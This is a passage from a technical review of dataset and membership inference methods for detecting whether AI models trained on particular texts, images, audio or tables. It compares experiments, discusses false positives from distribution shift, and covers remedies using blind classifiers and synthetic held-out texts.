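Another experiment by Puerto and colleagues largely avoids the problem of differences between training and validation texts. They further trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on documents from the Pile's validation split and drew non-members from the test split. The Pile's developers had held out both splits, and the original model had trained on neither, so there is less reason to expect the splits to differ in anything other than their use in the further training.

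| Part of the Pile | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 0.587 | 0.582 | 1.000 |
| Wikipedia | 0.577 | 0.590 | 0.997 |
| GitHub | 0.559 | 0.579 | 0.885 |

On Wikipedia, 100 documents gave an AUC above 0.9. For the same model, the AUC was only 0.665 with 500 Wikipedia documents from its original training. This is good evidence that pooling can turn a weak signal from training into a reliable one. But the model made four passes over a small collection at the end of its training, so each document probably had a much stronger effect on the model than a document used once among billions of others.

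Task-specific fine-tuning was even easier to detect. Puerto and colleagues tested a version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, that they had fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning. The AUC was 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for a collection of 20. They also mixed non-member questions into the member collections. When these made up 20% of a collection, the method still classified it as a member, but at 50% it was right only half the time. A writer could therefore weaken her case by including many passages that the provider had not used.

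### Newer open models

The Pythia models date from 2023, and developers now train models in several stages, often with carefully selected data near the end. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested membership inference on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public at every stage. They scored texts individually, so their results show how much signal a pooled test could use but do not replicate dataset inference.

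The non-members came from the same sources as the training data, excluding any text in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also appeared in the training corpus. Members were then selected to have similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality scores. A classifier using only word counts could not tell the two groups apart (average AUC 0.50).

The zlib ratio was the best method that needed no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68 across all models and training stages. On pre-training data alone, its average was 0.59, compared with 0.56 for perplexity and 0.51 for Min-K%++. Curated mathematics problems from the middle stage of training were much easier to identify than other texts. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that. The main findings held for the newer OLMo 3 and for two other model families.

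If the pre-training AUC of 0.59 were due entirely to training, a pooled test would need only about 100 texts on each side to reach a t of 2.31, the level at which ten equal p-values combine to 0.1. That estimate may be too low, because the overlap filter removed non-members with many familiar phrases and no equivalent filter was applied to members. Members could therefore be easier to predict because they contain more stock phrases, a difference that word counts would not fully capture.

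The OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues avoids this weakness because they chose at random which document in each pair to train on. But their estimate of 13 pairs depends on the twin model. A direct replication could keep the random assignment but use only the features available to an arbiter, then run the full test on hundreds of documents. Testing the same documents on the official OLMo 2 model, which did not train on the inserted texts, would provide the control that the Pythia experiment lacks.

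## Versions for other models and other kinds of access

The experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 all used language models whose losses an investigator can read. Researchers have since adapted dataset inference to images, sound and tables, and to services that return only text.

### Learned weights and equal weights

In 2025, Dubiński and colleagues extended dataset inference to diffusion models under the name CDI (copyrighted data identification). A diffusion model generates images or sound by removing noise step by step. In training, the developer mixes noise ε into an example x,

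xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

and the model f learns to predict the noise. The step t sets how much noise the mixture contains, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction:

L = ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖².

CDI uses this loss in place of token probabilities. According to *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, which applies CDI to sound, the loss separates members from non-members best at about t = 100. The prediction is easy for both groups with less noise and hard for both with much more. Other features combine the losses from several steps, or measure the error on the most influential parts of the example after those parts are replaced with noise.

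Like the language-model version, CDI learns its weights on one part of the data and runs the t-test on another. However, it learns the weights with logistic regression and averages the p-values over several random splits. Twice the average of valid p-values is also a valid p-value, so rejecting the null hypothesis when the average is at most 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

A simpler rule works for some image models. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn an image into a sequence of tokens and predict those tokens much as a language model does. Features designed for language models work only weakly on these models. The best one identified 16.68% of members at a threshold that flags 1% of non-members.

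The signal becomes much stronger with a feature specific to these models, which learn to predict images both with and without a label such as "dog". Kowalczuk and colleagues replaced the raw probabilities with the difference between the two predictions,

Δ(x, c) = p(x | c) − p(x | no label),

where c is the label. Detection then rose to as much as 94.57% at the same false-positive rate, compared with 6.38% for comparable attacks on diffusion models.

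Kowalczuk and colleagues found that their features were consistently higher for members, so they normalised each one and added them up without learning any weights. Their test needed as few as four suspect images, while the diffusion version needs at least 200. With four images on each side, a p-value of 0.01 requires the mean scores to be about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so the signal must be very strong. Equal weights make such small samples possible, because a regression on several features can't be fitted to two or three images.

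The audio study used both rules, each with a different type of model. It took members from each model's training split and non-members from its test split, and looked for the smallest number of suspect samples that gave an average p-value of 0.01 or less.

| Model | Type | Training data | Best AUC of a single feature | Scoring rule | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| AudioGen | Autoregressive | about 4,000 hours | 0.553 | Sum | 900 |
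| FIGARO | Autoregressive | 176,000 music files | 0.517 | Sum | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | Diffusion | 29,500 hours | 0.548 | Logistic regression | 300 |
| TANGO | Diffusion | 46,000 clips | 0.705 | Logistic regression | 20 |

These numbers cannot show which rule is better, because the two rules were never applied to the same model. TANGO probably needed the fewest samples because it overfitted to its small training set.

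Learned weights matter more when some features are much stronger than others. For AudioGen, all six reported features have AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56. They all point in the right direction and none is much better than the others, so equal weights lose little. For TANGO, two loss features have AUCs of about 0.70 and the other four are between 0.51 and 0.53. If the scores were normally distributed and the features uncorrelated, an unweighted sum of the six would have an AUC of about 0.69, which is worse than using the best feature alone. The best possible weights would give about 0.77 under the same assumptions, but the two loss features almost certainly overlap, which would lower that figure.

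Learned weights are most useful when only a few features help distinguish training text from unseen text, or when the tester does not know in advance whether a high or low value of a feature is evidence of training. Both are true of text from the Pile, where the difference in perplexity between training and unseen text had opposite signs on StackExchange and Ubuntu chat logs. An unweighted sum would be a poor choice for the writer's book.

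FIGARO's result is puzzling because none of its six reported features has an AUC above 0.517. Under the normal approximation, a test that succeeds with 300 samples needs a combined score with an AUC of about 0.57. The combined score may include other features with more signal, but the study does not explain the difference.

Even the successful tests may be impractical for a single musician. The study concludes that most of the models require more samples than an individual artist is likely to have. AudioCaps, a collection used to train three of the four models, consists of ten-second clips, so 900 of them amount to two and a half hours of sound. A musician could cut long recordings into short clips, but clips from the same recording are not independent.

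### Services that return only text

An arbiter cannot compute the features without token probabilities or losses. In July 2025, Zhou and colleagues wrote that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude returned only text, through both their web interfaces and their APIs. Providers can change this, so the arbiter would need to check the current documentation for the model in dispute. Probabilities for the tokens that a model generates would not be enough, because the features require the probability of every token in the writer's passage, including words that the model would not have chosen.

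Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, propose a way round this called CatShift. It needs a service that lets customers fine-tune the suspect model, and it has four steps:

1. Divide the suspect texts into two groups, and split every text into a first half (the prompt) and a second half (the completion).
2. Ask the original model to complete the prompts in the second group, always taking its most likely next token.
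3. Fine-tune the model on the first group and ask for the same completions again.
4. Measure how similar each new completion is to the old one, do the same for held-out texts, and compare the two sets of similarities.

Low similarity means fine-tuning changed the output a lot. Xiong and colleagues expect larger changes if the model has already trained on the suspect texts, because fine-tuning would reactivate what it had learned. One could also expect the opposite, since a model that already predicts a text well has less to learn from it.

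Their theoretical argument uses an approximation for the change in the model's predictions,

D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ I(θ) Δθ,

where Δθ is the change in the weights and I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. They argue that this sensitivity is greater for members because the model is more confident about them. But confidence alone has the opposite effect. In a choice between two tokens, the sensitivity of the probabilities to the model's underlying scores is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9. The case for CatShift therefore rests on its experiments.

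Xiong and colleagues tested it on all 22 parts of the Pile, fine-tuning on 600 texts from each. They then measured how well the p-values ranked training sets above validation sets:

| Model | AUC of CatShift | AUC of the 2024 method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.979 | 0.789 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 0.941 | 0.820 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 1.000 | 0.928 |

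At the fixed threshold of 0.1, CatShift detected training on 15 of the 22 parts for the Pythia model, with no false positives. The paper's headline detection rate of 95% for the same model, or 21 parts, requires a higher threshold, which the researchers could set only because they knew the right answers. At 0.1, CatShift produced one false positive on each of the two GPT-Neo models.

CatShift also makes different errors from methods based on probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that it missed training most often on arXiv, where Puerto and colleagues had their greatest success. Its false-positive rate was highest on Project Gutenberg books, which suggests it could wrongly indicate training in a dispute about a novel.

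The comparison between suspect and held-out texts has two problems. The first is that, in the paper's formulas, the same fine-tuned model completes both. Fine-tuning on the printed passages would teach the model the style of the finished book, so its completions of other printed passages might change more than its completions of the drafts, even if the provider had never trained on the book. The Pile experiment largely avoids this because its suspect and held-out texts come from the same collections.

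The second problem is that CatShift uses a two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. As Xiong and colleagues define it, a low p-value can mean that the suspect outputs changed either more or less than the held-out outputs, but only a larger change would support the accusation. A one-sided version would fix this.

They also ran CatShift on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at an estimated cost of $156 per dataset. The p-value was 0.00006 for books labelled as members in BookMIA, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, and 0.711 for books labelled as non-members. This shows that the procedure can run on a commercial service, but two p-values are not enough to establish an error rate. The labels are also less certain than those for the Pile, because OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

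CatShift assumes that the provider offers fine-tuning for the exact model in dispute, that fine-tuning changes the weights, and that the provider does not update the model between the two rounds of questions. A provider could try to hide the signal by adding noise to the outputs. In a test on YouTube subtitles, moderate noise left the p-value below 0.1. Enough noise to raise the p-value to 0.248 also increased the model's perplexity from 22.9 to 54.5.

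Zhou and colleagues' method compares the suspect model's answers with those of open models before and after the open models are fine-tuned on the disputed data. It does not require the ability to fine-tune the suspect model. The data must consist of questions and answers, such as the datasets developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

Checking whether the suspect model gives the same answers as the dataset would be unreliable, partly because some questions have only one sensible answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly the same answer as one such dataset to 263 of 1,506 information-retrieval questions before fine-tuning on it, and to 290 afterwards. But on classification questions, the number rose from 168 to 869 of 2,136.

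Zhou and colleagues therefore use five open models to find the informative questions, keeping only those where fine-tuning moves all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's answer. They then put these questions to the suspect model. A question counts as evidence of training if, for every open model, the suspect model's answer is much closer to the fine-tuned version's answer than to the original version's. If more questions count for training than against it, they conclude that the provider used the data.

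In the main experiment, the method gave the right answer for all 160 combinations of dataset and suspect model. In a harder test, it wrongly flagged 5 of 100 innocent models that had trained on a different half of the same dataset. Adding more varied open models reduced such errors. Without the filter, the method classified every suspect model as innocent.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) describes a method that is meant to work without comparable unpublished drafts from the writer or specially trained comparison models. Zhou and colleagues instead need open models that have never trained on the disputed data, which may be hard to find for a well-known book. Their method decides by simple majority rather than by computing a p-value, so the arbiter cannot set the false-positive rate in advance.

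The experiments are also limited to fine-tuning on questions and answers, often over several passes. A book that appears once among trillions of words of training data is much less likely to change a model's answers noticeably. The method became unreliable when the developer had trained on less than half of the dataset.

### Signals inside the model

An investigator with full access to a model could look for traces of training in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Excess Separability* (August 2026) develops such a test for benchmark contamination, when a developer trains a model on the questions later used to evaluate it. The test examines the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model reads and updates.

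The method starts with suspect questions and twice as many comparable questions that the model has not seen. At every layer, a linear classifier called a probe is trained to separate the two sets using the activations at the end of each question. The probe doesn't use activations from the answer, because it might then detect that the model knows the answer rather than that the model has seen the question.

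A probe will also pick up differences in wording or subject, known here as nuisance differences. In simulations, training a second classifier on the text alone and subtracting its accuracy from the probe's did not reliably correct for these differences. With no contamination, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 98.8% as the second classifier's features increased from 96 to 1,200. The extra features made that classifier less accurate, so the subtraction removed too little.

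The final version looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = Σ wₗ (Aₗ − Bₗ).

Here Aₗ is the accuracy at layer l, and the weights wₗ sum to zero, so a constant advantage across all layers cancels out. Bₗ is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on two groups of unseen questions, chosen to be about as easy to separate by their words as the suspect and unseen sets are. Subtracting Bₗ removes the pattern that nuisance differences alone would produce. A permutation test then shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe to find how large T could be by chance.

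This worked in simulations but found no contamination in real models. All four tests on Pythia models with well-matched texts from the Pile were negative. The study also included a model whose developers had deliberately inserted a random part of a benchmark into its training data. One of four tests on this model gave a p-value of 0.0075 for questions inserted 7 times, but the tests on questions inserted 50 times were not significant. The estimate of Bₗ varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as it did by chance in the permutation test. Allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, and the study draws no conclusion from this result.

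More access therefore does not always give more evidence. The study's check of the Pile is still useful for dataset inference. On GitHub and Wikipedia, a classifier that never used the suspect model separated training from validation texts with an accuracy of only 49% to 52%. In these two parts, at least, the 500 texts from each side had no obvious difference that could explain Maini and colleagues' results. The check does not cover the parts with few documents, such as the book collections.

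### Tables as single units

Every version so far collects evidence from many examples within the suspect set, but tabular foundation models need a different approach. Such a model takes a partly labelled table, for example of patients with and without a diagnosis, and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. During pre-training it learns from a large collection of tables. The developer may sample different rows each time, shuffle or drop columns, and choose a new column to predict.

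A tabular foundation model's prediction for a row depends on the rest of the table, so a single row has little meaning on its own. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) treats each table as one member or non-member and describes it with a fingerprint of up to 678 features.

To compute a feature, they alter the table in a series of steps, record some property of the model's predictions at each step, and reduce the results to one number. For example, they copy rows into the labelled part of the table with the wrong labels, then have the model predict labels for the same rows. A model that wasn't trained on the table is likely to repeat the wrong labels, while one that was may have memorized enough to predict the correct ones. The feature could be the slope of the loss against the number of wrong labels.

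An owner with one suspect table has only one fingerprint, so a t-test is impossible. Wahdany and colleagues instead compare it with the fingerprints of n tables that the model has not seen. They use an algorithm that gives each fingerprint an anomaly score, with higher scores for more unusual ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of known tables with a score at least as high) / (n + 1).

With n other tables, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 of them. The formula also assumes that the procedure treats the suspect and known tables alike. Wahdany and colleagues violate this assumption by using the suspect tables to choose which features to keep, so their p-values may not be exact.

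They also test an easier case, in which a company audits its own model and can train a classifier on known member and non-member tables. In both cases, they repeat the analysis on a control model, TabPFN-2.5, which trained only on synthetic tables and shares no members with the models under test. The Pythia experiment lacked this kind of control.

| Model | Training tables | Outside owner: AUC | Control | Company audit: AUC | Control |
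|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real | 0.652 | 0.442 | 0.994 | 0.689 |
| TabDPT | 123 real | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| nanoTabPFN | 690,000 synthetic | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Synthetic, then a few real | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

In the company audit, the analysis reaches an AUC of 0.695 on TabDPT, but it also reaches 0.611 on a control model that never trained on the tables. The TabDPT result is therefore considerably weaker evidence of training than it would seem without the control. An auditor who already knows many of SAP-RPT-1-OSS's training tables can clearly identify tables it trained on, but an outside owner gets a much weaker result.

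Experiments with nanoTabPFN suggest that the type of training data matters more than model size. Enlarging the model from 3.72 million to 115.8 million parameters did not make the test succeed, but training it on real tables raised the AUC to 0.92. Wahdany and colleagues also generated synthetic tables that kept only the column distributions and pairwise correlations of real ones, and these still gave a detectable signal. The test may therefore respond to a table's overall statistics as well as to its rows. An owner would then find it harder to tell whether a developer had trained on her table or on one with very similar statistics.

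## False positives when the held-out texts differ from the suspect texts

Maini and colleagues set three conditions for using dataset inference on a language model:

- The suspect and held-out texts are IID.
- The held-out texts are private to the writer, and none of them are in the model's training data.
- The arbiter can obtain the model's loss.

The test can give a false positive if the suspect and held-out texts are not IID. It may also miss real training if the provider trained on the held-out texts too, because both sets then look like members.

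Maini and colleagues concede that the conditions on the data may seem hard to meet, and they point to drafts as a natural source of held-out texts. But drafts rarely meet both conditions. A late draft shares most of its sentences with the printed chapter, so a model trained on the book has in effect trained on much of the draft. An early draft shares fewer sentences, but it is rougher, and that alone may make it harder for a model to predict.

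### How a shift passes the t-test

The regression on split A is fitted to labels that record only which set each text came from, not membership, so it gives weight to any feature that separates the two sets, whatever the cause.

Suppose the writer's drafts contain typing errors that her editor later corrected. The errors raise the drafts' perplexity, so the regression gives perplexity a positive weight, and the printed passages get lower scores. If the drafts are instead in plainer language than the finished book, their perplexity is lower, the regression gives perplexity a negative weight, and the printed passages again get lower scores. A shift in either direction therefore counts as evidence of training in the test. A rule with fixed weights would produce a false positive only if the shift changed the features in the same direction as membership does.

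Testing on split B does not prevent the false positive, because the typing errors or plainer language occur in that split too. If these differences separate the scores with an AUC of 0.55, the expected t with 1,000 texts on each side is 4.0, the same as if training had caused the separation. Adding more texts makes a false positive more likely, because the shift stays the same size while the standard error shrinks. With 10,000 texts on each side, even an AUC of 0.52 gives an expected t of 5.0 and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

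### The experiment with one blogger's posts

Zhao and colleagues tested the writer's situation under nearly ideal conditions. They collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, all from the same field and all newer than the Pile. After removing figures, tables, videos and links, they shuffled the posts and divided them into member, non-member and held-out sets. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the 450 member posts for one pass. Then they ran dataset inference with the non-member posts as the suspect set. The model had not trained on the suspect or held-out posts, so the test should not have flagged the suspect set.

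| Passages taken from each post | AUC of a text classifier | p-value of dataset inference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.552 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.532 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.582 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.586 | below 0.001 |

All five results are false positives. The text classifier in the middle column is a two-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture, which Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch to tell the non-member posts from the held-out posts by their text alone. With five passages per post, the classifier barely beat chance, yet dataset inference still gave a p-value of 0.002. In a single test with 1,000 texts on each side, that p-value would correspond to an AUC of about 0.54, so the membership features may well have separated the sets better than the classifier did. Pythia had been trained on the whole Pile, while the classifier had been trained only on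 the blog posts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positives to the posts' subjects. Each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so any random division will leave some topics on only one side. Taking more passages from each post makes this worse, because passages from the same post are not independent (the design effect). A test with 1,000 passages per side, 25 from each post, draws on only 40 posts per side. The risk of a false positive grows if passages from the same post land in both splits.

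This explanation suggests that the test could be fixed without collecting new data, by keeping each post within one split and counting it as one observation. Because the researchers shuffled whole posts, the posts are exchangeable, so the revised test should give false positives no more often than its threshold allows. The experiment is strong evidence against treating passages as independent texts, but weaker evidence that two random samples of a blogger's posts differ systematically.

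A real dispute is harder because a writer doesn't choose at random which posts to publish. She may hold back posts that are unfinished, off-topic or poor, and counting each post once would not remove that kind of difference between the published and unpublished posts.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that a dishonest accuser could deliberately choose mismatched held-out texts. She would not need to know which kind of text the model predicts more easily, because fitting the regression determines the direction of the difference. The provider would have trouble exposing the trick because it is not allowed to see the held-out texts. An arbiter could reduce the risk by drawing the held-out texts at random from the writer's complete unpublished archive instead of letting her choose them.

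### Text-only classifiers as a check

An arbiter can look for a shift by training a classifier to separate the two sets without ever querying the suspect model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, call such classifiers blind. They used three simple techniques:

- finding the dates mentioned in a text and checking whether any fall after a cutoff
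- fitting a classifier to the words a text contains, regardless of order
- searching for short strings that occur in many members and few non-members

On each of eight published benchmarks for membership inference, the blind methods beat the best reported attack, even though the attacks could use the model. The three benchmarks below are instructive because their creators had tried to match members and non-members. Each figure is the percentage of members identified when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged as members.

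| Benchmark | How its creators matched the two groups | Best reported attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| arXiv | Papers from the months just before and just after the cutoff | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions filtered to be hard to tell apart on average | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books first published between 1850 and 1910 in both groups | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The clues were often trivial. Project Gutenberg had changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html" between the two collections. The LAION-MI non-members were machine translations into English, and the translation model never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. In the arXiv benchmark, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the terms "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the ICCV conference's submission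 deadline was the same month.

Das and colleagues also examined BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts. Their word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.914. The AUC was still 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier relied on more than the names of particular characters.

If a blind classifier beats chance on the writer's texts, the arbiter can no longer confidently attribute a low p-value to training. The provider may still have trained on the suspect texts, because the classifier may be detecting a difference, such as in link endings, that would have almost no effect on the mean loss over a long passage.

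A classifier AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out a false positive, either. The blog experiment produced one with a classifier AUC of 0.520. An arbiter who tested a classifier on 500 suspect and 500 held-out texts could not distinguish that value from 0.5, because the standard error is about 0.018. Yet a shift that separated the membership scores of the two sets with an AUC of 0.52 would give a p-value below 0.1 in 62% of tests with 1,000 texts from each set.

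One type of classifier can miss a difference that another detects. Zhao and colleagues produced one set of artificial texts that a word-based classifier could not tell from the originals (AUC 0.502), while their small neural network reached 0.589. Two sets can also match on average but remain distinguishable because of a few unusual texts, a problem that Das and colleagues call distinguishable tails. Trimming the extreme scores before the t-test gives some protection, but only against unusual texts that have extreme scores.

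The check works better as a supplement to good design. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their own models, so they could draw the training and held-out texts from the same corpora. They then confirmed that blind classifiers performed near chance. In a dispute over a finished model, the arbiter cannot control which texts the provider used, so the argument depends much more on the classifier.

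### Synthetic held-out texts

Zhao and colleagues propose doing without the writer's unpublished texts altogether. Their version needs only the suspect documents and a second language model, the generator, which writes the held-out set. The arbiter would

1. cut the documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, with a cap on the number from any one document;
2. shuffle the passages from all the documents together, and divide them into a training group and a test group;
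3. fine-tune the generator on the training group, to predict each next token;
4. cut each passage in the test group in two, and have the generator write a new second part to follow the first.

The real second parts become the suspect set, and the generator's versions become the held-out set. In one example, a patent describes a portable storage device for sports equipment. The real text continues with hockey sticks and the synthetic text with basketballs.

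Each real continuation is paired with a synthetic one that starts at the same point in the same sentence, which removes many differences of subject and position. Shuffling passages instead of whole documents lets the generator learn the subjects and names in each document from its other passages. The method also meets the privacy condition, because the provider cannot have trained on texts that did not yet exist.

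The researchers used Meta's Llama 3 8B as the generator and compared their method with three alternatives. Lower AUCs mean the synthetic texts are closer to the real ones.

| Source of the synthetic texts | AUC of the word-based classifier | AUC of the neural classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo, paraphrasing | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, completing a text | 0.792 | 0.992 |
| Generator trained to prefer human text | 0.502 | 0.589 |
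| Generator trained on the suspect texts | 0.500 | 0.522 |

GPT-4 Turbo gave itself away partly by overusing words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

The method needs a lot of text. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 passages of 64 tokens. Zhao and colleagues set aside 2,000 passages for the two classifiers and the t-test, so a single novel would leave nothing for training the generator. With passages of 32 tokens, which they used for some parts of the Pile, about 2,000 passages would be left for training it.

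### Comparing two classifiers

Even the best synthetic texts differ slightly from real ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran the ordinary t-test on them, the p-value was below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the suspect texts. They therefore added a correction they call post-hoc calibration.

The correction assumes that the difference between human and machine writing is visible in the text, whereas membership shows only in the suspect model's outputs. The arbiter trains two classifiers on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic passages, and each estimates the probability that a passage is synthetic. The text-only classifier, c_text, reads the passage. The combined classifier, c_comb, also uses the membership features from the suspect model. On 1,000 further pairs, a one-sided t-test checks whether, on average,

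c_comb(x_syn) − c_comb(x_real) > c_text(x_syn) − c_text(x_real),

where x_real is a real continuation and x_syn is its synthetic partner.

Suppose the text-only classifier gives a synthetic passage a probability of 0.52 and its real partner 0.49, a gap of 0.03. The combined classifier gives them 0.56 and 0.47, a gap of 0.09, so the membership features have widened the gap by 0.06. If the average increase over all pairs is reliably above zero, the arbiter concludes that the provider trained on the suspect texts.

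The method also limits the weights in the combined classifier. Synthetic text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, the opposite of what membership would produce. An unrestricted regression would give perplexity a negative weight and so count a difference that points away from membership as evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by passing each weight through the function σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), which keeps it between 0 and 1, so a feature that points the wrong way can get a weight near zero.

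The comparison is fair only if the text-only classifier finds nearly everything that distinguishes the real passages from the synthetic ones. The suspect model's loss depends on the text as well as on training, and it may reflect differences in style that a small classifier misses. The combined classifier would then outperform the text-only one even if the provider had not trained on the suspect texts. In the simulations in *Excess Separability*, subtracting the accuracy of a text-only classifier failed for a related reason.

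### Detection and false positives with synthetic texts

The new version gave the right answer on the blog posts, using a p-value threshold of 0.05. For posts in the training data, the membership features raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01). For posts outside it, the AUC went from 0.538 to 0.539 (p = 0.13). The results were also correct when the model was fine-tuned with ten passes or with updates to all the weights.

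Zhao and colleagues then tested 16 parts of the Pile on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table lists the seven parts with the lowest p-values for non-members. "Gain" is the AUC of the combined classifier minus the AUC of the text-only classifier.

| Part of the Pile | Gain, members | p-value, members | Gain, non-members | p-value, non-members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StackExchange | 0.058 | below 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
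| GitHub | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| EuroParl | 0.060 | below 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| FreeLaw | 0.056 | below 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| PubMed Central | 0.035 | below 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Ubuntu | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Hacker News | 0.040 | below 0.001 | −0.013 | 0.43 |

On the other nine parts, the p-values were at most 0.04 for members and at least 0.74 for non-members. At the threshold of 0.05, all 32 results are correct. At the 2024 paper's threshold of 0.1, four of the 16 non-member sets would be false positives. The paper's text says that every non-member p-value is above 0.1, but its table contradicts this.

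The margins are sometimes narrow. The membership features gained 0.025 on EuroParl texts the model had never seen, more than the 0.021 they gained on GitHub texts it had trained on.

Further tests covered 11 parts of the Pile and four other sizes of Pythia. All 44 member sets had p-values of 0.04 or less. At least seven of the 44 non-member sets had p-values below 0.1, and the lowest were 0.05. Zhao and colleagues say they combine the p-values from several random seeds with the Šidák correction, which is what the 2024 paper calls its stricter formula. If they used that formula with ten seeds, a combined p-value of 0.07 means that the individual p-values averaged less than 0.0075. That would rarely happen by chance, so something other than membership was probably separating the sets.

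The researchers also removed a larger share of outliers for smaller models, with a ratio ranging from 0.01 for the largest model to 0.2 for the smallest. They could check these settings against known answers, but an arbiter would have to fix the ratio beforehand without them. The varying ratio also makes another odd result harder to interpret. On ten of the 11 parts, the combined classifier's AUC for members was lower with the largest model than with the smallest, although larger models tend to memorise more.

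An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave these p-values on the Pile:

| Version of the method | Members | Non-members |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | below 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary t-test instead of two classifiers | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| No limit on the weights | 0.004 | 0.43 |
| Any of the three other sources of synthetic text | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No cutting and shuffling of passages | 1.0 | 1.0 |
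| No comparison of continuations | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Comparing two classifiers prevents the false positives. Limiting the weights helped less, since the results were correct without it, although removing the limit lowered the non-member p-value on the blog posts from 0.13 to 0.08. Poor synthetic texts caused missed detections in this study. When a classifier can nearly get the answer from the text alone, the membership features add little.

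### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) found in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that poor synthetic texts can also cause false positives. Their study is the main outside test of both versions, though Dubiński has written other papers with two of the researchers behind the synthetic version. They used four features (perplexity, Min-K%, Max-K% and the zlib ratio) and a threshold of 0.1.

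One experiment used four Pythia models and 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, to imitate a dataset of modest size. Another used instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them on the training split of GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but not on the training splits of MMLU (exam questions) or DROP (reading comprehension).

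| Suspect texts | Correct result | Original test: "trained on" | Synthetic version: "trained on" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pile, training texts | Trained on | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Pile, unseen texts | Not trained on | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| GSM8K, training split | Trained on | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| MMLU and DROP, training splits | Not trained on | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The original test worked fairly well on the Pile, where the held-out texts came from the same source as the suspect texts. It missed only the web pages from Common Crawl. On the benchmarks, it returned "trained on" for every training split, including the six that the developers had not used. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction. If so, the three correct results on GSM8K are weak evidence, because the same kind of difference could have produced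 them.

An experiment with PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, gives even stronger evidence of this problem because it includes a control. The suspect texts came from the alignment data, which the developers use late in training to adjust a model's behaviour. The original test gave a p-value of 0.00 for the finished chat models, which had trained on these texts, and also for all five base models, which had not yet reached that stage. Without the base models, the results for the chat models would have looked like strong evidence of training.

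With 2,000 documents, the synthetic version detected none of the actual training on the Pile, and its only four positive results were false positives on Hacker News, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.049. The text-only classifier recognised the synthetic texts easily, with AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.90. Zarzecki and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data for the generator. Length may also have contributed, since their generator wrote continuations of 128 tokens, whereas Zhao and colleagues limited whole passages to 64 tokens because shorter ones came out better.

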